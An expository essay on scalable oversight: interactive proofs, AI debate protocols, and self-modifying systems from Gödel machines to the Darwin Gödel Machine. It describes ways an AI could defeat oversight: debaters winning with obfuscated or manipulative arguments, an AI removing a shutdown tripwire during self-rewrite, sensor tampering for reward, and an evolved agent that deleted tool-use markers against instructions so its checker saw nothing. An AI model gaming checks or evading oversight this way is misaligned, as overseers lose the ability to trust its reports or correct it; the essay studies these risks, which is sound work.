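Suppose a supplier tells the plant's engineer that two wiring diagrams are different, meaning that no relabelling of the components turns one into the other. No known type of short certificate proves this for every such pair. The engineer can instead toss a coin in secret to pick one diagram, relabel its components at random, show the supplier the result and ask which diagram it came from. A supplier with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the diagrams differ, but can only guess if they are the same apart from their labels, because the relabelled diagram is then equally likely to have come from either.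 If the engineer repeats the test 20 times, a lying supplier has about a one in a million chance of guessing right every time.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The verifier has polynomial time and a source of random numbers, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The class IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes" but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The verifier can therefore check who wins the 150-round game against an opponent at the plant, even though a complete strategy would be far too long to write down.

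### Checking a controller with impossible inputs

The method of Lund and his colleagues can confirm that a controller has no bad input. Suppose a controller has two signals, x₁ and x₂, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and it wrongly opens the valve when both are on. The product x₁x₂ is 1 for this bad input and 0 for the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is the number of bad inputs, 1. A dishonest supplier claims that the sum is 0. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101.

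1. The engineer asks for the total as a function of x₁. The true answer is x₁·0 + x₁·1 = x₁, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The supplier has to invent a function whose values add up to 0, such as 1 − 2x₁.
2. The engineer picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for x₁. The supplier now has to defend a total of 1 − 10 = −9, while the true total is 5.
3. The engineer asks for the remaining total as a function of x₂. The true answer is 5x₂, and again the supplier has to invent something else.
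4. The engineer picks a random value for x₂, say 7, works out 5 × 7 = 35 without help and compares it with the supplier's function.

The engineer accepts only straight lines as answers. Two different lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most a one in 101 chance of turning the lie into a true statement. A real controller needs more rounds, curves instead of lines and a much larger prime. For the 300-signal controller with 10,000 components, a prime above 2³⁰⁰ keeps the chance of a successful lie below one in 10⁸⁰.

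Interaction reduces the verifier's work but not the prover's. The honest supplier still has to add up the results for 2³⁰⁰ inputs or find a shortcut that nobody knows. The engineer also needs the controller's formula, because the check involves evaluating it with a signal set to 5, a value that no real signal can have.

### A formula played as a debate

In debate, a second AI system takes over finding the lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems against each other in a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

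To see what such a debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program. Suppose Alice, the first debater, asserts this:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x or y) and (y or z) and (not-y or not-z).

Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables, and her opponent Bob chooses values for the "for every" variables. Alice opens with x = true, Bob answers y = true, and Alice replies z = false. The judge substitutes the three values, finds something true in each bracket and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had chosen y = false, she would have won with z = true. Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, which is what it means for her assertion to be true. But if she had opened with x = false, Bob could have made the first bracket fail by choosing y = false.

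Now suppose Alice asserts that one choice of x and z works for every y. This is false, because she has to choose z before Bob chooses y, and he can always win by giving y the same value as z. If both are true, the third bracket fails, and if both are false, the second fails. But if Alice plays x = true and z = true and Bob carelessly answers y = false, all three brackets hold and the judge approves a false assertion. The judge sees only one sequence of moves, which is good evidence only if both sides played well.

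Such debates are the same kind of game as the 150-round one at the plant, and deciding who wins them is PSPACE-complete. Any question in PSPACE therefore translates into such a game, and optimal play gives the right answer even though the judge only evaluates a formula. Debates of polynomial length can't answer questions outside PSPACE, because deciding who wins one is a question in PSPACE.

Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a false claim to one that is easy to check. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She must then say how many are below 50 and how many are not. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after at most seven splits her false claim is about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13. For the numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes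 about n splits.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't need to read much of the transcript either. Suppose the debaters disagree about what the plant's controller does on one input. Alice writes down the value of each of its 10,000 components, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 14 bits to learn which component Bob means and three more to check it. The same method works on the judge's own calculations, so the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits for any question that debate can decide.

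Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge reads about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. That is too low in general, since their proof gives three plus the logarithm of the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n³ components, where n is the input length in bits, the judge would read about 63 bits, which is still very few. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

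### Ranking proposals by complexity class

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended this analysis to other training proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time could give feedback under which any optimal model answers correctly.

| Class | Proposals that reach at least this class |
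|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning, in which a model copies a person |
| PSPACE | Debate; amplification, in which a model imitates a person who can consult the model; recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help a person evaluate the next model |
| EXP | Market making, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction |
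| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent |
| R, all decidable questions | Amplification and market making with pointers, which let a text refer to other texts too long to read |

Hubinger later marked the list as out of date, because a further proof moved amplification without pointers up to EXP.

In the proofs for amplification, a person simulates one step of a computation and asks the model for the final result. If the model is right about computations with k steps left, imitating this person makes it right about those with k + 1. An optimal model is therefore right about every computation that halts. If the computation takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, the model has to give the result without carrying them out.

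One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the safety case. If P and PSPACE differ, no physical machine can efficiently solve every problem that an optimal model would solve, so nobody can build an optimal model. The existing safety arguments apply only to optimal models.

Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are only an analogy. People can solve small cases of satisfiability, which is NP-complete in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. The commenter still found results about optimal models useful, and trusted reinforcement learning algorithms more if there was a proof that they converge to the best policy. Irving and colleagues had also called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

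Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, agree with the objection on the physical limits. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come mostly from what it has learned about the world. For example, predicting protein shapes looks like an NP-hard problem, but AlphaFold can do it, probably because it has learned which cases nature produces.

The comparison with convergence proofs would be reassuring if slightly worse play led to slightly worse answers, but the PSPACE theorem doesn't show this, and in the formula game one careless move reversed the verdict. Real debaters will make mistakes, so it matters more whether an honest debater can beat a liar of similar strength, and in the original protocol the honest debater sometimes can't.

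### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had turned up in experiments with debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with Barnes's example of a number N that is the product of two very large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor of N.

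Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which one. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again. To keep picking a range whose statement is false until only a single number is left, he would have to factor N, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible. Alice therefore wins almost every time, even though both debaters know that her conclusion is wrong. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, which assumes that Bob can factor N.

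One way to protect Bob is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a judge could check. Bob can then find a wrong step in about the time it took to write them all. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, develops this approach and proves that the debater with the correct answer gets the larger expected payoff even if that debater's computing time is limited. But the debaters can no longer expand only the disputed part of an argument. An AI that writes software, for example, would have to explain and justify every line of a large program in advance.

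Prover-estimator debate keeps the expansion on demand but gives Bob a different job. He estimates how likely Alice's statements are to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the current claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
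4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round, and the possible rewards grow. At the end, a human judges one small claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

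In the factoring example, Bob can win without knowing which of Alice's ten statements is false, as long as Alice can't find it any better than he can. He can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every statement a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion a 0% chance. Alice will then probably pick a true statement, and his estimate for it is off by only a tenth. After another round of the same kind, his error is a hundredth.

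But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a correct argument. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with 100 steps. Bob says one of them must be wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice knows all the steps are right, but whichever one she picks, she can only show that his estimate is off by 1%. The protocol can't distinguish this case from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. If two thirds of a large number of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most of them do has ρ of about 4, because reversing the majority would require misjudging a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable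 ones.

Their main theorem gives one guarantee for honest provers and another against dishonest ones. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over d rounds, whatever Bob does. The theorem allows exceptions on a small fraction of questions. In the other direction, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to

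(the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. Lying on many questions therefore costs Alice part of her reward. This second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer but gives a liar no advantage. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

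Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound they prove allows for far more. For a question of n bits, Bob's circuit may have on the order of q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η² components, each of which may run Alice's program. If each round has nine sub-claims and six are true, a majority vote has ρ = 3. With five rounds, a question of 1,000 bits and η at a tenth of the honest payoff, Bob may then need about 10²¹ runs of Alice's program, assuming the bound's unknown constant is 1. The full argument ends in only 9⁵ = 59,049 small claims, so checking all of them would take far less computation. Under this bound, prover-estimator debate takes less computation than exhaustive checking only if the argument is very deep and ρ² is less than q.

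The figure is an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need much less. But the proof doesn't show how to train him. It builds his strategy by gradually correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. It also fits that strategy to one fixed Alice, so developers would have to keep retraining Bob as she improves.

### Testing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same kind of argument. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but she also says which of them are true. Bob then checks ρ, which measures how easily errors could reverse the conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one, and the debate continues with that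 sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support her claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so if Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false statement. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could reverse the majority, and he would find it only one time in 50.

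With five levels of 99 sub-claims each, one debate has at least a (17/66)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 880, of exposing a lie. About 4,100 debates raise that chance to 99%, with at most one human judgement per debate, while checking everything would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgements. Bob's probabilities are easy to find for a majority vote, but for an irregular rule he may have to solve an optimisation problem with up to 2ᑫ constraints.

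Here the honest strategies work on every question against every opponent, whereas prover-estimator debate gives Bob a guarantee only on average and only once he knows Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to the human's judgement is through questions. In the example, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 860 human judgements.

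The proof of IP = PSPACE avoids this limit because its verifier has a formula and can evaluate it at values like x₁ = 5. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could evaluate human judgement this way, since they would essentially have to read the code that produces that judgement.

Mathematical proofs remain a bad fit for these protocols because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

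### Training provers and debaters

If a formal verifier exists, developers can train a model to produce proofs it accepts. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum did this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) with a transformer of 6.3 million parameters that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and a proof is the equation 18 − 12 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier checks the equation and that 6 divides both numbers.

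A model trained only to give answers was almost always right but proved none of its answers. Training it on examples of accepted proofs let it prove its answer for 60.3% of pairs, and adding the intermediate steps of the calculation raised this to 96.0%. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, however badly the training went. In the other 4% of cases, the user gets no confirmation.

Most tasks have no such verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day study verifiers that are trained networks and learn to question stronger, untrusted networks. They compare several protocols on a version of the wiring-diagram problem and on finding bugs in computer programs, with language models as provers and verifiers. A trained verifier can be wrong in ways that the equation check can't, so the guarantee depends on what the verifier has learned.

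Debaters also have to learn what convinces their judge, and Lechner and colleagues show that competition can hinder this learning. In one of their examples, the debaters answer the same yes-or-no question many times. Bob loses any round in which Alice has the right answer and a conclusive argument, whatever he does. If he cares only about his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including never objecting. Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and a weak argument, and if Bob never objects, she wins every round and never changes her mind. Counting only the rounds Bob could have won solves the problem in this example. In another example, competing debaters can be wrong half the time forever, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake.

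The best-known experiments with language models give more encouraging results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the debate, including quotations from the story that software had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate.

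*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive findings on debate come from experiments that withhold material, such as a story, from the judge. That judge depends on the debaters for facts, which is a different handicap from being unable to follow their reasoning. The paper proposes having the two models try to resolve their disagreement instead, and tests this on expert-level questions. It doesn't claim that this method handles dishonest models better than debate does.

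### What the human judge supplies

OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022 partly to find out whether theorems like IP = PSPACE could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth from a powerful AI. He objected that the theorems require a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as one. He suggested that formulating such a statement might be 90% of the problem, though he still hoped the research would be productive.

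Debate avoids part of the difficulty because the judge doesn't need a formula for what people want. Suppose Alice says a new controller will never do anything the plant's owners would object to. Bob can answer with a particular situation and what the controller would do in it, and the judge only has to say whether that is acceptable. The judge therefore considers one case at a time and leaves the claim about all situations to the debaters. The judge must also accept the rules for combining sub-claims, such as the rule that a majority of papers settles a question.

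The theorems treat these human verdicts as correct. Suppose the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol wrongly rejects 1% of true statements. An honest Alice loses about 41 of the 4,100 debates, and a dishonest Alice may lose only about five more, which is hard to tell from chance. Running many more debates would reveal the difference if the judge's errors were random, but not if people consistently misjudge some kind of question, because a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards it.

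Judging errors can also multiply during training. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the extra mistakes stay close to k. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that allow for judging errors. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and anyone using them has to measure both rates for each application.

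A debate can also do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can ensure a correct answer and accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys to the judge. In the debate about the plant's controller, for example, Alice could win with true statements chosen to make the judge more willing to approve the next controller.

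## Early proposals for machines that prove their own changes safe

With debate or proof-carrying code, one party builds a system and another checks it before anyone uses it. A system that improves itself might replace its code too often for people to check every version, so it would have to do much of the checking itself. During the 2000s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that such checking would require something close to mathematical proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, designed a machine that would use proofs to check its own changes.

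### Goals that survive rewriting

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ruled out any safety measure that relies on an AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a measure might work at first but would fail as the system improved. He also assumed, to be cautious, that people could not control an advanced system by force. Safety would therefore depend on the system's own goals staying benevolent through every rewrite.

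But Yudkowsky did not want to freeze those goals. His ideal Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well meant, and it could redesign itself if somebody later found a better approach. This makes it harder to say what the system should prove. It could prove that version 2 has the same goal as version 1, which is a precise claim, but requiring this proof would preserve the programmers' mistakes. Proving that version 2 corrects its goals as the programmers would want is closer to the ideal, but nobody knows how to write that claim as a formula, and coherent extrapolated volition was only an outline of one.

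In the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) answered Rice's theorem by pointing out that engineers can choose designs they understand. He modelled self-modification on chip design. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers guide a computer towards a formal proof that the design is correct, and the computer checks every step. This makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas a person checking the longer proof would probably miss an error. Theorem provers in 2006 could not design and verify a whole chip by themselves. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine an engineer's inventiveness with a proof checker's reliability, and so keep its goals stable through many changes to itself.

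### Small risks repeated a billion times

An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but a change that damages its goals may be permanent, because the new version has no reason to restore the old goals. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore imagined an AI that has to make a million code changes in a row without a single catastrophic one.

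If each change independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in N changes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Risk per change | Total risk after a million changes | Total risk after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If each of N independent changes has a 1/N chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63% for large N, because (1 − 1/N)ᴺ is close to 1/e, or about 37%. A one in a billion chance per change would therefore be too high over a billion changes, and few engineers could show that the chance is even that low for a change to a complicated program.

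The calculation assumes that the risks of the changes are independent. Suppose instead that a proof checker approves every change, and there is a 1% chance that the checker has a flaw that lets catastrophic changes through. If it has no flaw, none of the billion changes is catastrophic, so the total risk is at most 1% however many changes the system makes. Proof is attractive mainly because it moves the risk from the individual changes to a few shared parts, such as the checker and the axioms, which people can examine once.

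The total risk can also stay small if the risk of each change falls quickly. If the first change has a 1% risk and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2%. A more capable system might well make fewer mistakes, but there is no guarantee that its risk would fall this fast.

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees might be possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic. They wanted guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, not about what will happen in the world. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might have shown that it searched for winning positions, but not that it would win. They cited Schmidhuber's design as an existing "toy" example of a system with stable goals.

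### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be any existing learning program, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The process has five steps:

1. The designers write axioms in a formal language. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial software is, how the environment may respond to the machine's actions, and which inputs count as reward. They also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.
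2. A utility axiom states the goal. A typical one is the expected total reward from the present time t to the end of the machine's life T, or E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques. Each writes a candidate replacement program and builds a proof line by line. The only instructions for adding a line insert an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the memory, so a technique can't insert a false step.
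4. The searcher checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This states that, at some time t₁, the utility of switching to the candidate is higher than the utility of leaving the software as it is and continuing the search.
5. If t₁ has not passed, the machine waits for it and then runs the candidate, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

The axioms can describe the software that contains them without an infinite regress, just as some programs can print their own text.

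A proof doesn't need to give exact utilities, only to show which of the two is higher. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could double the speed of one of its subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's remaining life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile. In another example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now, change only that part of its plan and work out the details of the route later.

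### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". By this he means that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof is short. The machine compares switching with continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes everything the search might find later. Similarly, when someone is selling a house, an offer is worth accepting if it exceeds what waiting for later offers is likely to bring, even though a higher offer may exist somewhere. A much better program may also exist that the machine's searcher would take too long to find.

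The same reasoning covers later rewrites. The utility of a switch depends on everything the new program will do, including how it will change itself, so the machine must consider those changes before it switches. Schmidhuber also argues that the machine would not adopt a bogus utility function just because it promises huge rewards, since it would first have to prove that the new function is better according to its present one.

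The guarantee needs more than consistent axioms, because consistent axioms can still be false. For example, they could name the wrong valve as the dangerous one. The theorem also applies to whatever utility function the designers wrote, even if it is the wrong one. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the machine finds a way to tamper with the sensor that sets those bits, "tampering increases utility" may be a valid target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting environments" the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, and the machine may then delete its proof searcher.

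The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine ignores any improvement it can't prove useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such improvements can exist. Legg's result on predictors gives a reason to expect that large gains in ability will be among them, and Löb's theorem makes such proofs harder when the new program will itself act on proofs. Schmidhuber replied that people can't do much with unprovable improvements either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in tests. The original machine can do this only if it first proves that relying on the tests is worthwhile.

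He also suggested that a realistic machine should allow for faulty hardware, in which case its theorems would hold only with some probability. Each rewrite would then again carry a small risk, and these risks could accumulate as in the table above.

### The cost of finding a proof

The simplest proof searcher generates every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof. With k symbols, there are kᴸ strings of length L. If k is 50, a computer that had checked 10¹⁸ strings a second since the beginning of the universe would not yet have finished the strings of 21 symbols, and a formal proof about a real program can easily have millions of symbols.

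A cleverer general method probably can't be fast in the worst case either, because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, the problem Gödel described in his letter to von Neumann, is NP-complete. This assumes that n is written in unary, as a row of n marks, so that the input is at least as long as the proof.

Deciding whether a statement has a short proof is NP-hard, because a fast method for doing so would solve SAT. For any formula, one could apply the method to the statement "some assignment makes this formula true". If the statement is true, it has a proof of polynomial length that gives the assignment and evaluates the formula. If it is false, a sound theory has no proof of it.

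Schmidhuber's searcher tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of trying proofs directly. This saves time because a short program can write a very long proof. For example, a loop of a few instructions can write out a billion similar cases. The searcher gives each technique a starting probability P, which is lower for longer programs, and spends about a fraction P of its time on it. A technique that needs f steps therefore succeeds after roughly f/P total steps.

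Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, because 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But the constant can be enormous. If there are 16 possible instructions and the right technique is 30 instructions long, 1/P is 16³⁰, or about 10³⁶. Even if the technique needs only a million steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about three million times the age of the universe to find the proof.

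A Gödel machine can reduce this factor by rewriting its own searcher, unlike earlier designs, whose searchers were fixed. But it still has to find its first useful proof with its original searcher. Schmidhuber left open which theorems the designers should supply in advance to make that search practical.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation and discussed it in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). His version had a solver that does useful work, a searcher that looks for provably good changes, and a scheduler that divides time between them. The searcher could read and modify all three parts.

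Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and memory. Sleight divides a program's operation into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two, which gave about 50 million possible interruption points a second on a desktop computer. A program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the system that ran it. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

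Steunebrink had not finished the work on proofs. He was still encoding the rules of the system in a form that a program running on it could reason about. Theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change, but here it would include the running theorem prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He was not optimistic that a programmer could start such a machine and then just wait, and he thought that people might have to raise AI systems more as parents raise children, with regular tests and corrections.

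Thirteen years later, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) stated that a feasible implementation had "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known systems built from such agents use the Gödel machine's name but don't require proofs.

### Objections to relying on proof

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, objected in 2010 that provable safety is a mathematical concept, whereas real computers are physical objects. People's understanding of physics has changed radically before, and another change could make a proof irrelevant.

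Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had asked for less than Goertzel supposed. Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", which they took to mean that the AI would have to prove to itself that a change preserves its values, not that its designers would have to prove the change harmless in the world. The reply is partly convincing, because a proof about code on a chip relies on much less physics than a proof about the future. It is a weaker defense of the Gödel machine, whose target theorem compares expected rewards and so depends on axioms about the environment.

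Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala raised a more practical objection in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a January 2013 post on LessWrong. They expected that a team willing to use imperfect methods would build advanced AI before one that insisted on a perfect theory. The proof might also be wrong, and any real system would depart from the ideal design. They preferred a 40% chance of a method that is 40% safe to a 10% chance of perfect safety. Multiplying the figures gives the first option a 16% chance of a good outcome, compared with 10% for the second.

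Yudkowsky answered that his concern was cumulative risk and that he was not aiming for 100% safety. He wrote that over a billion modifications, any independent risk of damage to the goals would add up to nearly 1. That is too strong, since a risk of one in a trillion per modification adds up to only 0.1%, but it is right for any risk that people could plausibly measure. He also doubted the 40% figure because, in his experience, proposals that their inventors gave a 40% chance of working had no chance at all, and only someone who held a design to a higher standard would notice why.

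A commenter who worked in cryptography agreed with him about the difficulty but cautioned that a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal had turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

Others in the discussion proposed several layers of protection, so that a mistaken proof need not be fatal. One layer could be a tripwire, code that shuts the system down if it behaves suspiciously. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback but pointed out that the AI might remove one when it rewrites itself. To keep the tripwire, the AI would need goals that make stopping for an inspection better than carrying on. He called giving an AI such goals a hard open problem. He also thought that developers should treat an alarm as a reason to abandon the whole approach, but expected most of them to fix the visible fault and continue.

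### Replacing proofs with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself stays fixed, and the agent can change only the code around it. The system then repeats the following steps 80 times:

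1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tries the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

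The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the other kept only the latest agent.

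Keeping bad changes was part of the method. The line of agents that led to the winner on SWE-bench got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before it overtook all the others. This is a sensible way to search when a mistake only results in a low score in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agents can do little damage, but it would be a poor way to modify a system that is already running a chemical plant.

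Test scores can also overstate performance. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full set. A drop like this is common when picking the highest of many noisy scores.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found a more serious failure. Their language model sometimes reported using tools it had not used, and they asked the system to evolve agents that prevented this. Each real use of a tool left a marker in the logs, and a hidden function checked for markers that the model had copied into its own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers despite instructions not to, so the function had nothing to detect.

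A statistical version of the Gödel machine can make the tests stricter by accepting a change only when a confidence bound supports it. Suppose the old and new agents each try n randomly drawn tasks, scored between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the new agent if its average score is at least 0.05 higher. If the new agent is no better than the old one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of accepting it to e^(−n × 0.05²/2). With about 20,000 tasks, that chance is below one in 10¹¹. Over a billion changes, the chance of accepting any that isn't an improvement is at most 1%, if the system draws new tasks each time.

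This answers the cumulative-risk argument for average performance, and it takes surprisingly few tasks, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence. Rare catastrophes are much harder to exclude, as with random testing of the plant's controller. A change that raises the average score by 0.1 but opens the valve on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass, and ruling this out would take billions of tests for every change.

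Later systems have mostly tried to search better or to make more of themselves editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the agent and all its descendants (its clade). As in Schmidhuber's target theorem, the value of a change includes the later changes it makes possible, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this value from test scores. The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed archive and a fixed rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

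The safeguards in the Darwin Gödel Machine are the sandbox, time limits and a record of every change, which lets people review a run and return to an earlier agent. For more capable systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Engineers would need to verify this part only once, so its risk would not grow with the number of changes. But it could stop only the failures it detects, and the agent that removed the markers defeated its evaluation without changing the hidden function.

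## Trusting a successor: Löb's theorem and its bounded versions

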